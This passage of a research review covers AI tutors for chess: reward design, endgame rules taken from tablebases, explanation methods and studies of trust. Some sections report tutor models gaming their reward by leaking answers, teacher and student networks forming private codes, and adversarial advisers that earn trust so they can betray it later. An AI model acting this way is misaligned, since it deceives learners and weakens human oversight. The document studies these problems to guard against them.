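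Such penalties depend on the method used to detect leaks. *Sherpa*, a 2026 tutor-training project, uses a program to check each message for the final answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them. It measures how predictable the correct answer is before and after the rewriting, and lowers the reward if predictability rises by more than a set factor. In chess, this test would penalize a hint that names the square e7, but it might also penalize a good rule, because a rule is meant to make the right move easier to predict.

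Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the incentive to leak by changing the test. Their student faces a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, and the program hides everything the tutor wrote, leaving only the student's own notes. By the logic of the invented example, this should have made leaking pointless. Yet a small tutor that they trained with this test alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. They then added a rule that replaces the reward with a penalty if the tutor hands over the solution or says something false. This cut the rate to 31%, while the student's gain hardly changed, at 0.25 compared with 0.23. (A gain of 0.25 means that the student closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.)

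The student did about equally well whether it constructed the solution or copied it, so the test did not discourage the habit during training. In the invented example, the named move teaches nothing, but a complete maths solution probably also shows a method that the student can copy into its notes and reuse. The effect in chess may therefore depend heavily on whether the tutor gives away only a move or a whole line with reasons.

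Another option is to block any message that states the final answer, as *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does, so that the tutor only wastes a turn. When Xu and colleagues also penalised the tutor for blocked messages, its average score on a separate tutoring benchmark fell from 79.2% to as low as 66.0%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Macina and colleagues, who needed a penalty, because a blocked message can't raise the student's score. But Xu and colleagues tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, so their results don't show that it could solve others.

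Rewarding a tutor for a test right after one lesson can also discourage it from letting students work alone. During training, Macina and colleagues' largest tutor came to ask students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although nobody had explicitly rewarded this. But it stopped asking them to work on their own. Such requests would help only over several problems, and each training conversation covered just one. A chess tutor with the same kind of reward might never learn to withdraw its help.

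### Private codes

If the teacher and the student learn together, they may develop a code that nobody else can read. For example, a chess teacher might mention the weather whenever the best move is a knight move. A student model trained alongside it would learn the association and score well, but a person reading the same lesson would learn nothing. Researchers who study machine teaching call these "coding tricks". Fernandes and colleagues mention earlier explainers that highlighted only punctuation or very common words, and signaled the right label by which word they highlighted. That trick doesn't work in their own set-up because the student takes the test without highlights.

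In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch tested a simple remedy. They trained the student on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained a teacher to pick examples for it. In one task the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points. When both networks learned together, the student could reconstruct the rectangle from two points, but the points had no clear relation to its shape. The teacher trained with a frozen student picked points near opposite corners, as human teachers do.

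Another task used pictures that varied in size, colour, shape and border. To teach "red", a sensible teacher shows two red pictures that have nothing else in common. The frozen student's teacher chose examples this way 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random choice. The teacher that had learned together with its student never did. Training the student on random examples first and then training both networks together didn't help, so it seems the student must stay fixed.

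Today's student models are usually frozen language models that have learned English from human writing, which gives them some of the same protection. A teacher could still find odd phrases that work only on one model. Gooen's penalty for unreadable prompts addresses this. Researchers can also test the advice on students that weren't used in training, as in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), where a small model learns to advise one language model and can then advise others. Such tests make a private code less likely, though language models have a lot in common that they don't share with people.

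### Students unlike people

Milli and colleagues also tried their teachers' examples on people, with smaller benefits. In the picture task, 40 people who saw the teacher's examples classified new pictures correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random ones. In another task, each concept was a group of lines with two typical lengths, and the teacher showed one line of each length. People identified the whole concept correctly 18% of the time, compared with 8% with random examples. Many seem to have assumed that lengths in between also belonged. The student network had learned in training that every concept had two typical lengths, but nobody had told the people this.

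Unlike people, language models can keep a page of advice in their prompt without forgetting any of it. They also lack the moods and developing misconceptions of a human learner, as Macina and colleagues acknowledge. Their student's gains did not separate tutors well. Every competent tutor produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and tutors that gave away the answer in most conversations still produced 0.13 or 0.14.

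One response is to train the tutor on more varied students. Xu and colleagues gave their student models different preferences, such as wanting to compare two approaches or to see one step demonstrated. If the tutor's message didn't fit the student's preference, a program blocked it and sent back a complaint. The students' average success after tutoring was 48.6% with the untrained tutor, 52.0% with a tutor trained on a student without preferences, and 69.0% with one trained on a mixture of students. Training on the mixture even helped with the student that had no preferences. But the researchers wrote these preferences as rules, and a real student who asks for a comparison may learn well from a demonstration. Xu and colleagues also showed replies to 96 high school teachers, who preferred the trained tutor in 79.6% of comparisons that weren't ties. No human students took part, so the study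 didn't measure whether people learn more from the trained tutor.

Another response is to imitate real learners. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this in chess by training student models on the recorded moves of Lichess players. Its models of 30 individual players predicted the player's next move 51.5% of the time, compared with 45.4% for an engine built to predict human moves and 23.2% for GPT-5.4 when given a description of the player and some past games. After reading a tutor's hint about a mistake, the student models switched 90.7% of the time to the move the hint was steering towards.

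That last figure doesn't show that the actual players would have found the target moves, because a language model wrote the hints and an engine supplied the moves. One hint told a player to consider a queen check from the queenside without naming the square. The student model found the engine's move, but many club players wouldn't. A tutor that trains on unusually receptive students may learn to give hints that are too hard.

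Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor using a student model that represents players in general. The tutor was given a position and a player's bad move, and it wrote guidance. The student model then chose again, and the tutor's reward depended on how much higher Stockfish scored the new move than the bad one. Eight competitive players rated this tutor and two alternatives without knowing which was which.

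| How the tutor was trained | Replies without a misleading error | Guidance, out of 5 | Personalisation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Student model based on real players | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The new tutor came first on every measure. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the better student, but their reward also had two parts that the tutor trained with GPT-5.4 lacked, one for describing the board correctly and one for following the intended teaching style. These parts may well explain most of the lead in accuracy and personalisation, and the lead in guidance is much smaller. The student model also chose its move again in the same position, which is the test that favours explanation A. We don't yet know whether anyone plays better after lessons from this tutor.

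*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of tutors built on language models, notes that both training and evaluating these tutors depend on a believable simulated student. It ranks the kinds of evidence for a tutor from the quality of single replies, the weakest, to human learning and transfer, the strongest. By that standard, the teachers' votes for *Sherpa* and the players' ratings of the chess tutor are weak evidence.

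### Persuasive but false reasons

A tutor can give a false reason for a good move, as in the example of the fork. Testing the student on new positions can reveal this, since a student who follows a false rule will often choose bad moves. But if the winning move in every test position puts a knight in the centre, a student who has learned "put knights in the centre" will pass. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a person can cope with an adviser that deliberately misleads them.

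Miller and colleagues did not build their oracles, but they analyse when good advice shows that an adviser is friendly. Suppose a player may open two of many doors and gets an oracle's advice before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize at once. A hostile oracle would never do that, so a player who finds the great prize can trust the next piece of advice. Now suppose that another door hides a trap, which works only if the player opens that door second, and which does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle then gains by pointing to the great prize first and the trap second, so good advice no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. Chess is more like the game with the trap, because one late blunder can outweigh many good moves.

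In the proposed chess experiment, the player would choose a move before seeing the advice, and could then only keep it or switch to a suggested one. This would show how often the advice changed the player's move. Researchers could also measure how high the probability of a friendly oracle must be before the player stops ignoring the advice altogether. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%.

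Christiano's *Advisor games* uses a similar contest to define when a system's decisions are understandable. A friendly adviser and an adversarial one each propose a decision, and a human judge questions both without knowing which is which. The advisers may cite past examples, criticise each other's proposals or suggest calculations for the judge to run. The friendly adviser succeeds if the judge gets good results whatever the adversary does. For instance, an image-recognition program would be understandable if it could convince a blind person that its answer was right.

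Christiano admits that this definition has a glaring flaw. The judge can decide to trust a particular algorithm and then check only which adviser ran it. If both advisers claim to be reporting Stockfish's choice, the judge can make them narrow their disagreement until only one step of the calculation is left to check. This takes few rounds and identifies the right move, but the judge has no idea why it is right. Christiano suggests several patches, such as keeping the judge ignorant of how the friendly adviser works or requiring a simple judging procedure that would carry over to other tasks, but finds none of them very satisfactory. Testing the judge's own play afterwards would expose the problem, but it would also make the contest much slower.

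Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training systems on this kind of contest. Two programs take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues hope that each program will expose false reasons that the judge would have missed. Miller and colleagues suggest letting their two oracles debate in front of the player in the same way.

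In *Deception Chess*, a few volunteers tried a version with human advisers. A fairly weak player faced a computer opponent with help from one honest adviser and two liars, all stronger players. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. This liar had mostly recommended good moves to gain trust, planning to betray the player later, but the opponent collapsed first. The liar had also invented a danger to the player's queen to discredit a move that the honest adviser supported. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake. Later the honest adviser recommended giving up material to reach a winning endgame, but everyone found the advice too suspicious to follow.

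The organisers took the win as mildly good news, since the player could often recognise a good move without being able to find it. They warned that it was a single game and that the skill gap was smaller than they had wanted. In a second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two, so they had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser struggled to make a better case than the liars.

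## Teaching people from solved chess endgames

The idea of judging a machine by what its human students can do is older than today's language models. In 1988, Donald Michie divided machine-learning systems into three grades, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises:

- Weak: the system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: the system also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
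- Ultra-strong: the system also presents what it has learned so effectively that performance rises above that of a person who has studied only the training data.

The third grade is demanding because people can learn a lot from examples alone. To pass, a machine has to produce rules that add something to the examples. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, in the weak grade.

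Descriptions of the third grade differ on whose performance should rise. The 2018 summary refers to "joint performance", so it might be enough for people to perform well with assistance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) refers to the human's own performance, which is closer to retained skill and is also what experimenters have measured.

### Correct answers without reasons

Chess endgames show why a machine's knowledge may be hard to pass on to people. A tablebase gives correct answers without reasons, and nobody could memorise it. A person could in principle work out the same moves from the rules of chess, but this would take far too much calculation. Both methods fall outside what Michie called the "human window" of comprehension, which *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes as based on the brain's limits on storage and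 computation.

Written rules can exceed these limits too. In the early 1980s, researchers trained programs to classify endgame positions by how far they were from a win. The programs produced decision trees, which ask a series of questions about a position, each depending on the previous answer, until they reach a classification. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues recount in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021) that these trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them. Such a program arguably meets Michie's strong grade, since its tree is symbolic, but people can't easily learn from it.

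People can also study a database directly. John Roycroft, a British endgame expert, tried this in the 1980s with the ending of two bishops against a knight, and wrote about it in "Expert Against Oracle". The ending was a good choice because existing chess knowledge was little help. Ken Thompson's database had shown in 1983 that the bishops usually win, though it can take 66 moves, whereas players had long believed that the defender could often draw.

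Roycroft's study doesn't seem to have given other players a method they could follow. More than twenty years later, Guid wrote in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010) that this ending still had no known winning method. Students can use a database to see which of their moves were mistakes, but they have to find the general pattern themselves.

### Deriving instructions from a tablebase

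Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko, at the University of Ljubljana, had a program and a chess expert look for the pattern together. They chose an easier ending, in which a king, bishop and knight must checkmate a lone king. With best play this takes at most 33 moves, and the rules allow 50. Even so, the grandmaster Epishin failed to do it in a 2001 league game.

Chess books usually teach this ending in three phases. The attacker drives the defending king to the edge of the board, forces it into a corner of the bishop's colour, and then delivers checkmate. Guid argues that knowing these phases is hardly enough to win. The group wanted instructions that were more specific but still short enough to memorise.

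Each of their rules has a condition and a goal. If the position meets the condition, the student should aim for the goal, such as reducing the area available to the defending king. The student must be able to reach the goal within a fixed number of plies, which the researchers choose in advance to suit the level of the students. The rules came out of a repeated exchange between the expert and the program:

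1. The expert looks at a position, suggests a goal and gives reasons for it.
2. The program turns this into a rule and uses the tablebase to look for counterexamples, which are positions where a player can achieve the goal but ends up further from checkmate.
3. It shows the expert the counterexample that is furthest from checkmate.
4. The expert either corrects the rule or accepts the counterexample, if the play still makes overall progress.

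The last step allows rules that take longer to win than perfect play. In one counterexample, the attacker squeezed the defending king suboptimally, and the expert accepted this because a teacher wouldn't criticise a student for it. An earlier attempt by van den Herik and Herschberg in 1986 required optimal play in the same ending. It had very limited success, and they reported that translating the tablebase into rules was extremely difficult.

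The program also picked key positions from simulated games to illustrate the instructions. For example, one common sequence of seven perfect moves became three diagrams, each with a goal. A student who had memorised the seven moves wouldn't know how to continue if the defender played a different move, even a bad one, but the goals would still apply.

### Good rules and untested students

The resulting rules work for a computer. Guid gave them to a program that looked only six plies ahead, and had it play 100 random positions, each at least 28 moves from checkmate, against a perfect defender. The program won all 100, in an average of 32 moves when it took the quickest route to each goal and 38 when it took the slowest. Three leading engines of the time, also limited to six plies, won none of these positions within 50 moves.

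A student may still be unable to look six plies ahead without errors. A beginner could know the right goal but not see how to reach it, or could lose the knight on the way.

Three chess teachers, including two selectors of Slovenian national squads, judged the instructions suitable for teaching. In a separate test, the researchers derived rules for the simpler ending of king and rook against king, and asked four grandmasters to rate how human the play looked in each game, from 1 to 10. Play based on the rules averaged 6.7 and tablebase play 2.3, though one grandmaster gave the rules only 4.1. These ratings suggest that people would find the style of play familiar, but they don't show that anyone can learn it.

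The group also ran a pilot experiment with students and considered the result very positive, which is encouraging but much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would give. *Building an Intelligent Tutoring System for Chess Endgames* (Guid, Možina and colleagues, 2013) describes the tutoring program they went on to build around at most 11 rules. In its main mode, the program suggests a goal, checks each move and warns the student about errors. It keeps a running estimate of how well the student has mastered each rule, and students can ask to practise the ones they find hardest.

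In a second mode, the student plays the whole ending against the computer. The tutor doesn't intervene, and the student can't take moves back and can request only basic hints. With the hints switched off, this would be a good test of retained skill, especially since the program already records every move and how long it took. But Guid and colleagues left measuring the tutor's educational effect to future work.

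### The first tests of Michie's criterion

Controlled tests came later and used simpler tasks than chess. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, published in 2018. Participants learned to classify examples, and those who also saw logical rules that a program had learned from the same examples were better at classifying new ones.

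In a game, people have to consider how the opponent will reply, so a good rule may be harder to apply. Ai and colleagues therefore tested whether machine-learned rules help people play a simple game. They define the effect of an explanation as

$$E_{\text{ex}} = C_{\text{ex}} - C$$

where $C_{\text{ex}}$ is people's average accuracy on new material after briefly studying an explanation, and $C$ is their accuracy after studying the examples alone. An explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative. This resembles the reward that several researchers have proposed for training AI teachers, except that the students are people and the comparison group also gets to study.

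The researchers first used noughts and crosses, with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers on Mechanical Turk. They found no consistent effect. They suggest that the adults already knew the game too well to improve much, and that the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

They then disguised the game as the "Island Game", which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory contains one or more resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning sets match the lines of noughts and crosses, but most of the lines are no longer visible, so players were less likely to use what they already knew.

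A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning the game in one, two or three moves. The rules use "pairs", where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make two pairs at once while leaving the opponent with none. This is much like a fork in chess, because the opponent can block only one pair.

Participants first took a test of 15 positions, five of each type. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves and seeing which one was right. Half of them also saw MIPlain's explanations, in words and pictures. Finally, everyone took a second test without explanations, on rotated and flipped versions of the original positions.

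Of 90 participants from Mechanical Turk, the main analysis covers 58 whose first scores were close to average, with 29 in each group.

| Position | What the rule requires | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No benefit |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then use the two-move rule | Accuracy fell after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

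The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the explanations had no effect. The benefit is only modest evidence for Michie's criterion, because the researchers tested three types of position and found an improvement in only one. The evidence of harm is stronger. Results for a group of university students were inconclusive, but the analysis included only nine of them, and only two of those had learned without explanations.

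People took the second test right after the lesson, on altered versions of the first test's positions. It measured what they could do without help, unlike studies where players see explanations while choosing a move. It didn't measure whether the skill lasted or carried over to very different positions.

### Why a correct rule did harm

The three-move rule is correct, so the harm must come from how people learned or used it. Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window", with limits on how large a rule people can learn and how much effort it can take to apply.

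For the first limit, they treat a learner as someone searching through all the rules that might be right. If a rule has $n$ clauses, the number of possible rules is at most

$$m^n p^{\,n(1+j)}$$

where $m$ is the number of templates for a clause, $p$ is the number of basic ideas a clause can use, and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game these are 4, 2 and 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by $4 \times 2^3 = 32$. Four clauses allow about a million rules. The three-move rule has seven when written out in full, which allows about 34 billion.

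The researchers estimate that the online participants could handle about two clauses and the students about four. On this account, people learned only part of the three-move rule, which made their play worse. For example, someone who remembers only the first step may make a pair whenever possible, even when the opponent's block leaves no way to continue the attack.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. The estimates of two and four clauses come from how much of the three-move rule people could describe in writing. The researchers then use those estimates to explain why people did badly in three-move positions. A better test would be to estimate the limit from one game and use it to predict which rules will do harm in another.

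The second limit is on the mental effort of applying a rule, estimated by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Working out a single legal move takes 34, because it involves the board before the move, the board after it and a few other symbols.

By this count, the rule for winning in one move saves no effort, since it only amounts to looking for a winning move, which people would do anyway. This would explain why it didn't help. The two-move rule does save effort, because counting pairs is easier than checking every reply.

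The harm seems to come mainly from the size of the three-move rule. Ai and colleagues list the lack of shortcuts among the causes, but by their own calculations, applying the rule takes less effort than working out the win from the basic rules of the game. A rule that would save people effort can still harm them if they learn only part of it.

The participants' written descriptions also suggest that the rules were hard to learn. For two-move positions, the online participants who had seen explanations described the strategy well in 2 of 37 answers, compared with 1 of 33 for those who hadn't. Among the students, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9. Nobody in any group gave a good description for a three-move position. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that an explanation a student can follow may be too hard for someone else.

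### The order of lessons

If a rule is hard to learn because of its size, one solution is to teach it in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sorting instead of a game. Participants with no programming background learned to order objects by weight, using a balance scale that compares two at a time.

Merge sort is an efficient way to sort objects by weight. It starts with small groups that are already in order and merges them into larger ones until only one group is left. To merge two groups, a person compares the lightest remaining object in each, takes the lighter of the two, and repeats. Merging is therefore a skill within the larger skill of sorting.

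A program learned rules for merging and sorting. The researchers had it minimise both the length of a sorting method's description and the work the method requires, because a method that is short to describe can be slow to carry out. They then varied which skill people learned first and whether people saw explanations based on the program's rules.

People who learned merging first understood the material better, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Those who also saw explanations adapted their strategies and performed better. Ai and colleagues think the order matters because someone who already knows how to merge has far fewer sorting strategies to search through. Each clause a learner already knows in the formula for the Island Game would cut the possibilities by a factor of 32.

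The bishop-and-knight instructions already divide a long checkmate into smaller goals, so they would suit a similar experiment. One group could start with the final checkmate and work backwards, while another started by driving the king to the edge. Both groups, and a third that had studied only tablebase games, could then play the whole ending without hints. The third group is essential because Michie's criterion is whether people learn more from the instructions than from the examples.

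## Explanations shown to players while they choose a move

Most chess apps will highlight the engine's recommended move during a game, and adding a sentence about why the move is good would be a small change. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) ran the first direct test of whether explanations from a stronger engine improve people's results.

### Turning an evaluation into a reason

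Das and Chernova wanted to produce "rationales", which are reasons in ordinary language that suit the situation but don't expose the engine's inner workings. They used an older Stockfish, whose hand-written evaluation combined more than 100 named factors. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Stockfish recommends a move, and the program splits the evaluation behind it into its factors, such as mobility, danger to the king and passed pawns.
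2. The program puts the factors on a common scale, using each factor's average and spread over 120 random positions. Otherwise a factor that always has large values would dominate.
3. In one version, it adds three facts that a human expert would mention: whether the move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate within a move or two. These count for more than Stockfish's own factors.
4. It sorts everything by weight and keeps the top few.
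5. It writes a scripted sentence for each, worded positively or negatively depending on whether the factor helps the player.

The program might turn a high value for passed pawns into a sentence saying that the move helps a pawn advance towards promotion. If the player proposes a move from the worst third of those available, the program gives a reason against it instead.

The third step is needed because Stockfish finds checkmates by searching, so its evaluation had no factor for them. A reason based on the evaluation alone might be that the king is well placed, when the real point of the move is that it forces mate. Even with the expert's additions, it is doubtful that these reasons accurately reflect why Stockfish chose a move, because the factors describe how it scores a position, while its choice also depends on the search.

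### Three days of endgames

Das and Chernova recruited 68 people on Mechanical Turk who knew the rules of chess, and excluded eight who missed a day or won every game. The other 60 played nine short endgames a day for three days, always as White against Stockfish. Each position was new and could be won in fewer than five moves, though players had ten. They played the first three and last three games of each day without help. In the middle three, one group still had no help, a second saw the best move highlighted, a third also saw reasons based on Stockfish's evaluation, and a fourth saw reasons that included the expert's facts.

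The researchers measured retained skill by comparing the groups on the unaided games. They counted a win as 1 and a draw or running out of moves as ½. They also ranked each move among all the legal moves in the position.

| Comparison | Game results | Move ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons with expert facts vs no help | Better | Better |
| Reasons with expert facts vs highlighted move alone | Better | No significant difference |
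| Engine-only reasons vs no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine-only reasons vs highlighted move alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Reasons with expert facts vs engine-only reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Highlighting the best move gave no significant benefit over plain practice, although players saw about 18 recommended moves a day. This fits the view that people learn little from an engine's bare output, but the study averaged only 15 people per group and could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also doesn't establish that the expert's facts were responsible for any benefit, since the two groups that saw reasons did not differ significantly.

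The extra reasons may also have suited the test unusually well. They sometimes included the fact that checkmate was less than three moves away, and every test position had a quick win. A player who learned to look for checkmate would do well in these games, but might not play other endgames any better.

The move ranking is a crude measure. If a position has 30 legal moves and only one wins, a player who picks the second-best move still scores 97 out of 100. The game results are therefore probably more informative, and they were better for the reasons that included expert facts.

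Players who saw those reasons were also more likely than players who did not to believe they had improved. They believed this from the first day, when the groups' results did not yet differ significantly. The whole course lasted about an hour, so it provides little evidence about long-term learning. Other researchers, however, have compared hints with revealed moves over 12 weeks.

### Marking the pieces that matter

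A program can show a saliency map instead of a written reason. The map highlights pieces rather than pixels. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing a pawn on h7. The black king has to take the queen, and a rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a bishop guards the king's escape square. A good map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop.

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) made such maps by removing each piece except the kings in turn and rescoring the moves with the engine. Earlier methods also removed pieces, but they highlighted any piece whose removal changed the scores a lot. Removing a queen changes the score of nearly every move, so those methods would highlight the queen even when it was irrelevant to the move in question.

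Their own method, SARFA, first converts the scores of the legal moves into shares that add up to 1, with better moves getting larger shares. The importance of a piece is then

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D}$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece disappears, and $D$ is how much the other moves' shares change relative to one another. A piece scores highly only if $\Delta p$ is large and $D$ is small.

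In the main example, White moves a bishop to b6, trapping a rook and a queen, and a knight on a4 protects the bishop. Removing the knight makes this particular move much worse, so $\Delta p$ is large. Removing White's queen makes all the moves worse by about the same amount, so $\Delta p$ is small. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move attractive, so $D$ is large and the pawn scores low. With invented numbers, a piece with a $\Delta p$ of 0.6 scores 0.69 if $D$ is 0.25, but 0.30 if $D$ is 4.

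Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA scored a randomly chosen important piece higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. This shows that SARFA's maps look right to strong players, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity.

Puri and colleagues then gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of three methods.

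| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

The players could see the map while solving, so the results measure assisted performance. Players did much better with SARFA's maps than with no map, though Puri and colleagues report no significance test. They also write that Iyer and colleagues' maps were slightly better than no map, which contradicts their own figures.

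The benefit isn't surprising, because the program makes the map after the engine has found the answer. A player who sees a queen, a rook and a bishop highlighted has far fewer moves to consider. The map is a hint, and the experiment doesn't show whether using such maps helps people solve later puzzles without them. The maps from the two older methods seem to have made players do worse than they did with no help, presumably because they trusted the highlights and spent their time on the wrong pieces.

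Explaining a move by removing pieces also has limits. SARFA can't show that an empty square matters, though an open line is often the reason for a move. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, object that removing even one piece can change the nature of a position, which makes it hard to isolate what that piece contributed. They instead train a filter that hides as many pieces as it can from a chess network while the network still predicts good moves. The network can't have used anything the filter hid. However, the network has to be trained together with the filter, so for a large engine they train a copy that imitates the engine's move probabilities. The guarantee that hidden information went unused therefore applies to the copy, not to the original engine.

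### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains the evaluation of a position, rather than a move as a saliency map does, by giving each piece a share of the evaluation. The method converts Stockfish's score into White's probability of winning, so a one-pawn advantage for White becomes about 59%. It starts from a board with only the two kings, which counts as 50%, and adds the other pieces in every possible order. A piece's share is the average change in White's probability of winning when it is added.

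In Spinnato's first example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's move. Stockfish gives both sides equal chances. Three pieces can arrive in six orders, and the share of the rook on e4 works out like this:

| When the rook arrives | Number of orders | White's chances before | White's chances after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
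| First | 2 | 50.0% | 98.3% | +48.3 |
| After the other rook only | 1 | 98.0% | 99.7% | +1.7 |
| After the queen only | 1 | 1.7% | 27.7% | +26.0 |
| Last | 2 | 28.3% | 50.0% | +21.7 |

The average over the six orders is about +28 points. The other rook also gets +28 and the queen gets −56, so the shares cancel out and leave White at 50%.

These numbers are easy to misread. If the rook on e4 vanished from the actual position, White would lose 21.7 points, not 28. The larger figure includes boards that have little to do with this game, such as one with a single rook and no queen. The shares also don't show whether a piece can move, which a player would want to know. The rooks on e3 and e4 have the same share, but only the rook on e3 can legally move, because the one on e4 stands between the black queen and the white king.

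The shares are more informative in other positions. In one, a white rook is worth 56 points to White, while a black rook blocked in by pawns is worth only 32 to Black. In another, a white pawn counts against White because it blocks a possible checkmate. A teacher could use either position to start a discussion, but the learner would still have to work out why the numbers differ.

Spinnato has not tested the method on learners in a controlled study, so there is no evidence yet on whether it helps players choose better moves while they use it or retain skill afterward. The method takes about five minutes on a position with fourteen pieces besides the kings, so it suits endgames and sparse puzzles better than a full board.

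### Expertise and trust

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built a chess adviser, observed how people used it in an online experiment, and surveyed them about trust. People with more chess expertise trusted the adviser less. Bayer and colleagues conclude that explanations are vital for experts but that the focus on them may be overrated for people with little expertise.

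This is plausible because a strong player already has a favourite move and needs a reason to give it up, whereas a beginner may follow an engine with or without one. But the experiment studied how people respond to advice while they have it, which is closer to assisted performance than to retained skill. Beginners may still need an explanation to learn from a move, even if they would follow it without one.

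Outside chess, *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (2019) describes an experiment in which 529 people played a simple decision game with an assistant that sometimes made mistakes. People who said they knew the task well reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less. Explanations swayed only those who said they knew very little about the task. Yet showing explanations to people who reported more familiarity led to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The last two findings are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that explanations made people who said they knew the task well more careful.

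### Better decisions or more agreement

In other fields, researchers have run enough experiments to estimate how much explanations improve people's performance when they have AI advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks in which each decision is right or wrong. People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people without help by 0.52 standard deviations, which would put the average helped person ahead of about 70% of the unaided group. They did better than people who saw the AI's advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would put the average person ahead of about 54% of that group. When studies at high risk of bias were excluded, this second difference fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

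Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task, which might explain why results vary so much between studies. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it. Haag also left out studies that showed explanations only after the task, to help with later tasks, so the estimates are weak evidence about teaching.

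In chess, explanations compare especially poorly with advice alone, because a player can copy a strong engine's move without knowing the reason for it. A reason can still matter if the player wants to learn or has to decide whether to follow advice that may be wrong.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with the help of a fallible AI. They looked separately at how often people corrected a mistake after good advice and how often they abandoned a correct answer after bad advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which directly reduced how often people abandoned correct answers. But this transparency also made people trust the AI's competence more and see it as more responsible for the outcome, and both of these made them more likely to abandon a correct answer. Explanations had no comparable effects on how often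 people corrected mistakes. The evidence for the effects of trust is weaker, because the researchers could randomise who saw explanations but not how much each person trusted the AI.

It probably helps if players can check the reason themselves. "This move gives checkmate next turn" is easy to verify on the board, and a player who finds an escape for the king knows not to follow the advice. A claim about better mobility is much harder to refute, so it may only make the engine sound competent. This could be one reason Das and Chernova got clearer results with the expert's facts, although their data aren't enough to tell.

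People also have to read the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Players in Das and Chernova's experiment could also make the highlighted move without reading the accompanying sentence, so the experiment may understate how much an explanation can teach someone who has to think about it.

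## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to four top grandmasters without written explanations. They searched the program's network for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games, then showed the grandmasters positions where those concepts affected the best move. The search built on an earlier finding that the network's internal activity contains many concepts human players would recognise.

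### Human concepts in the network

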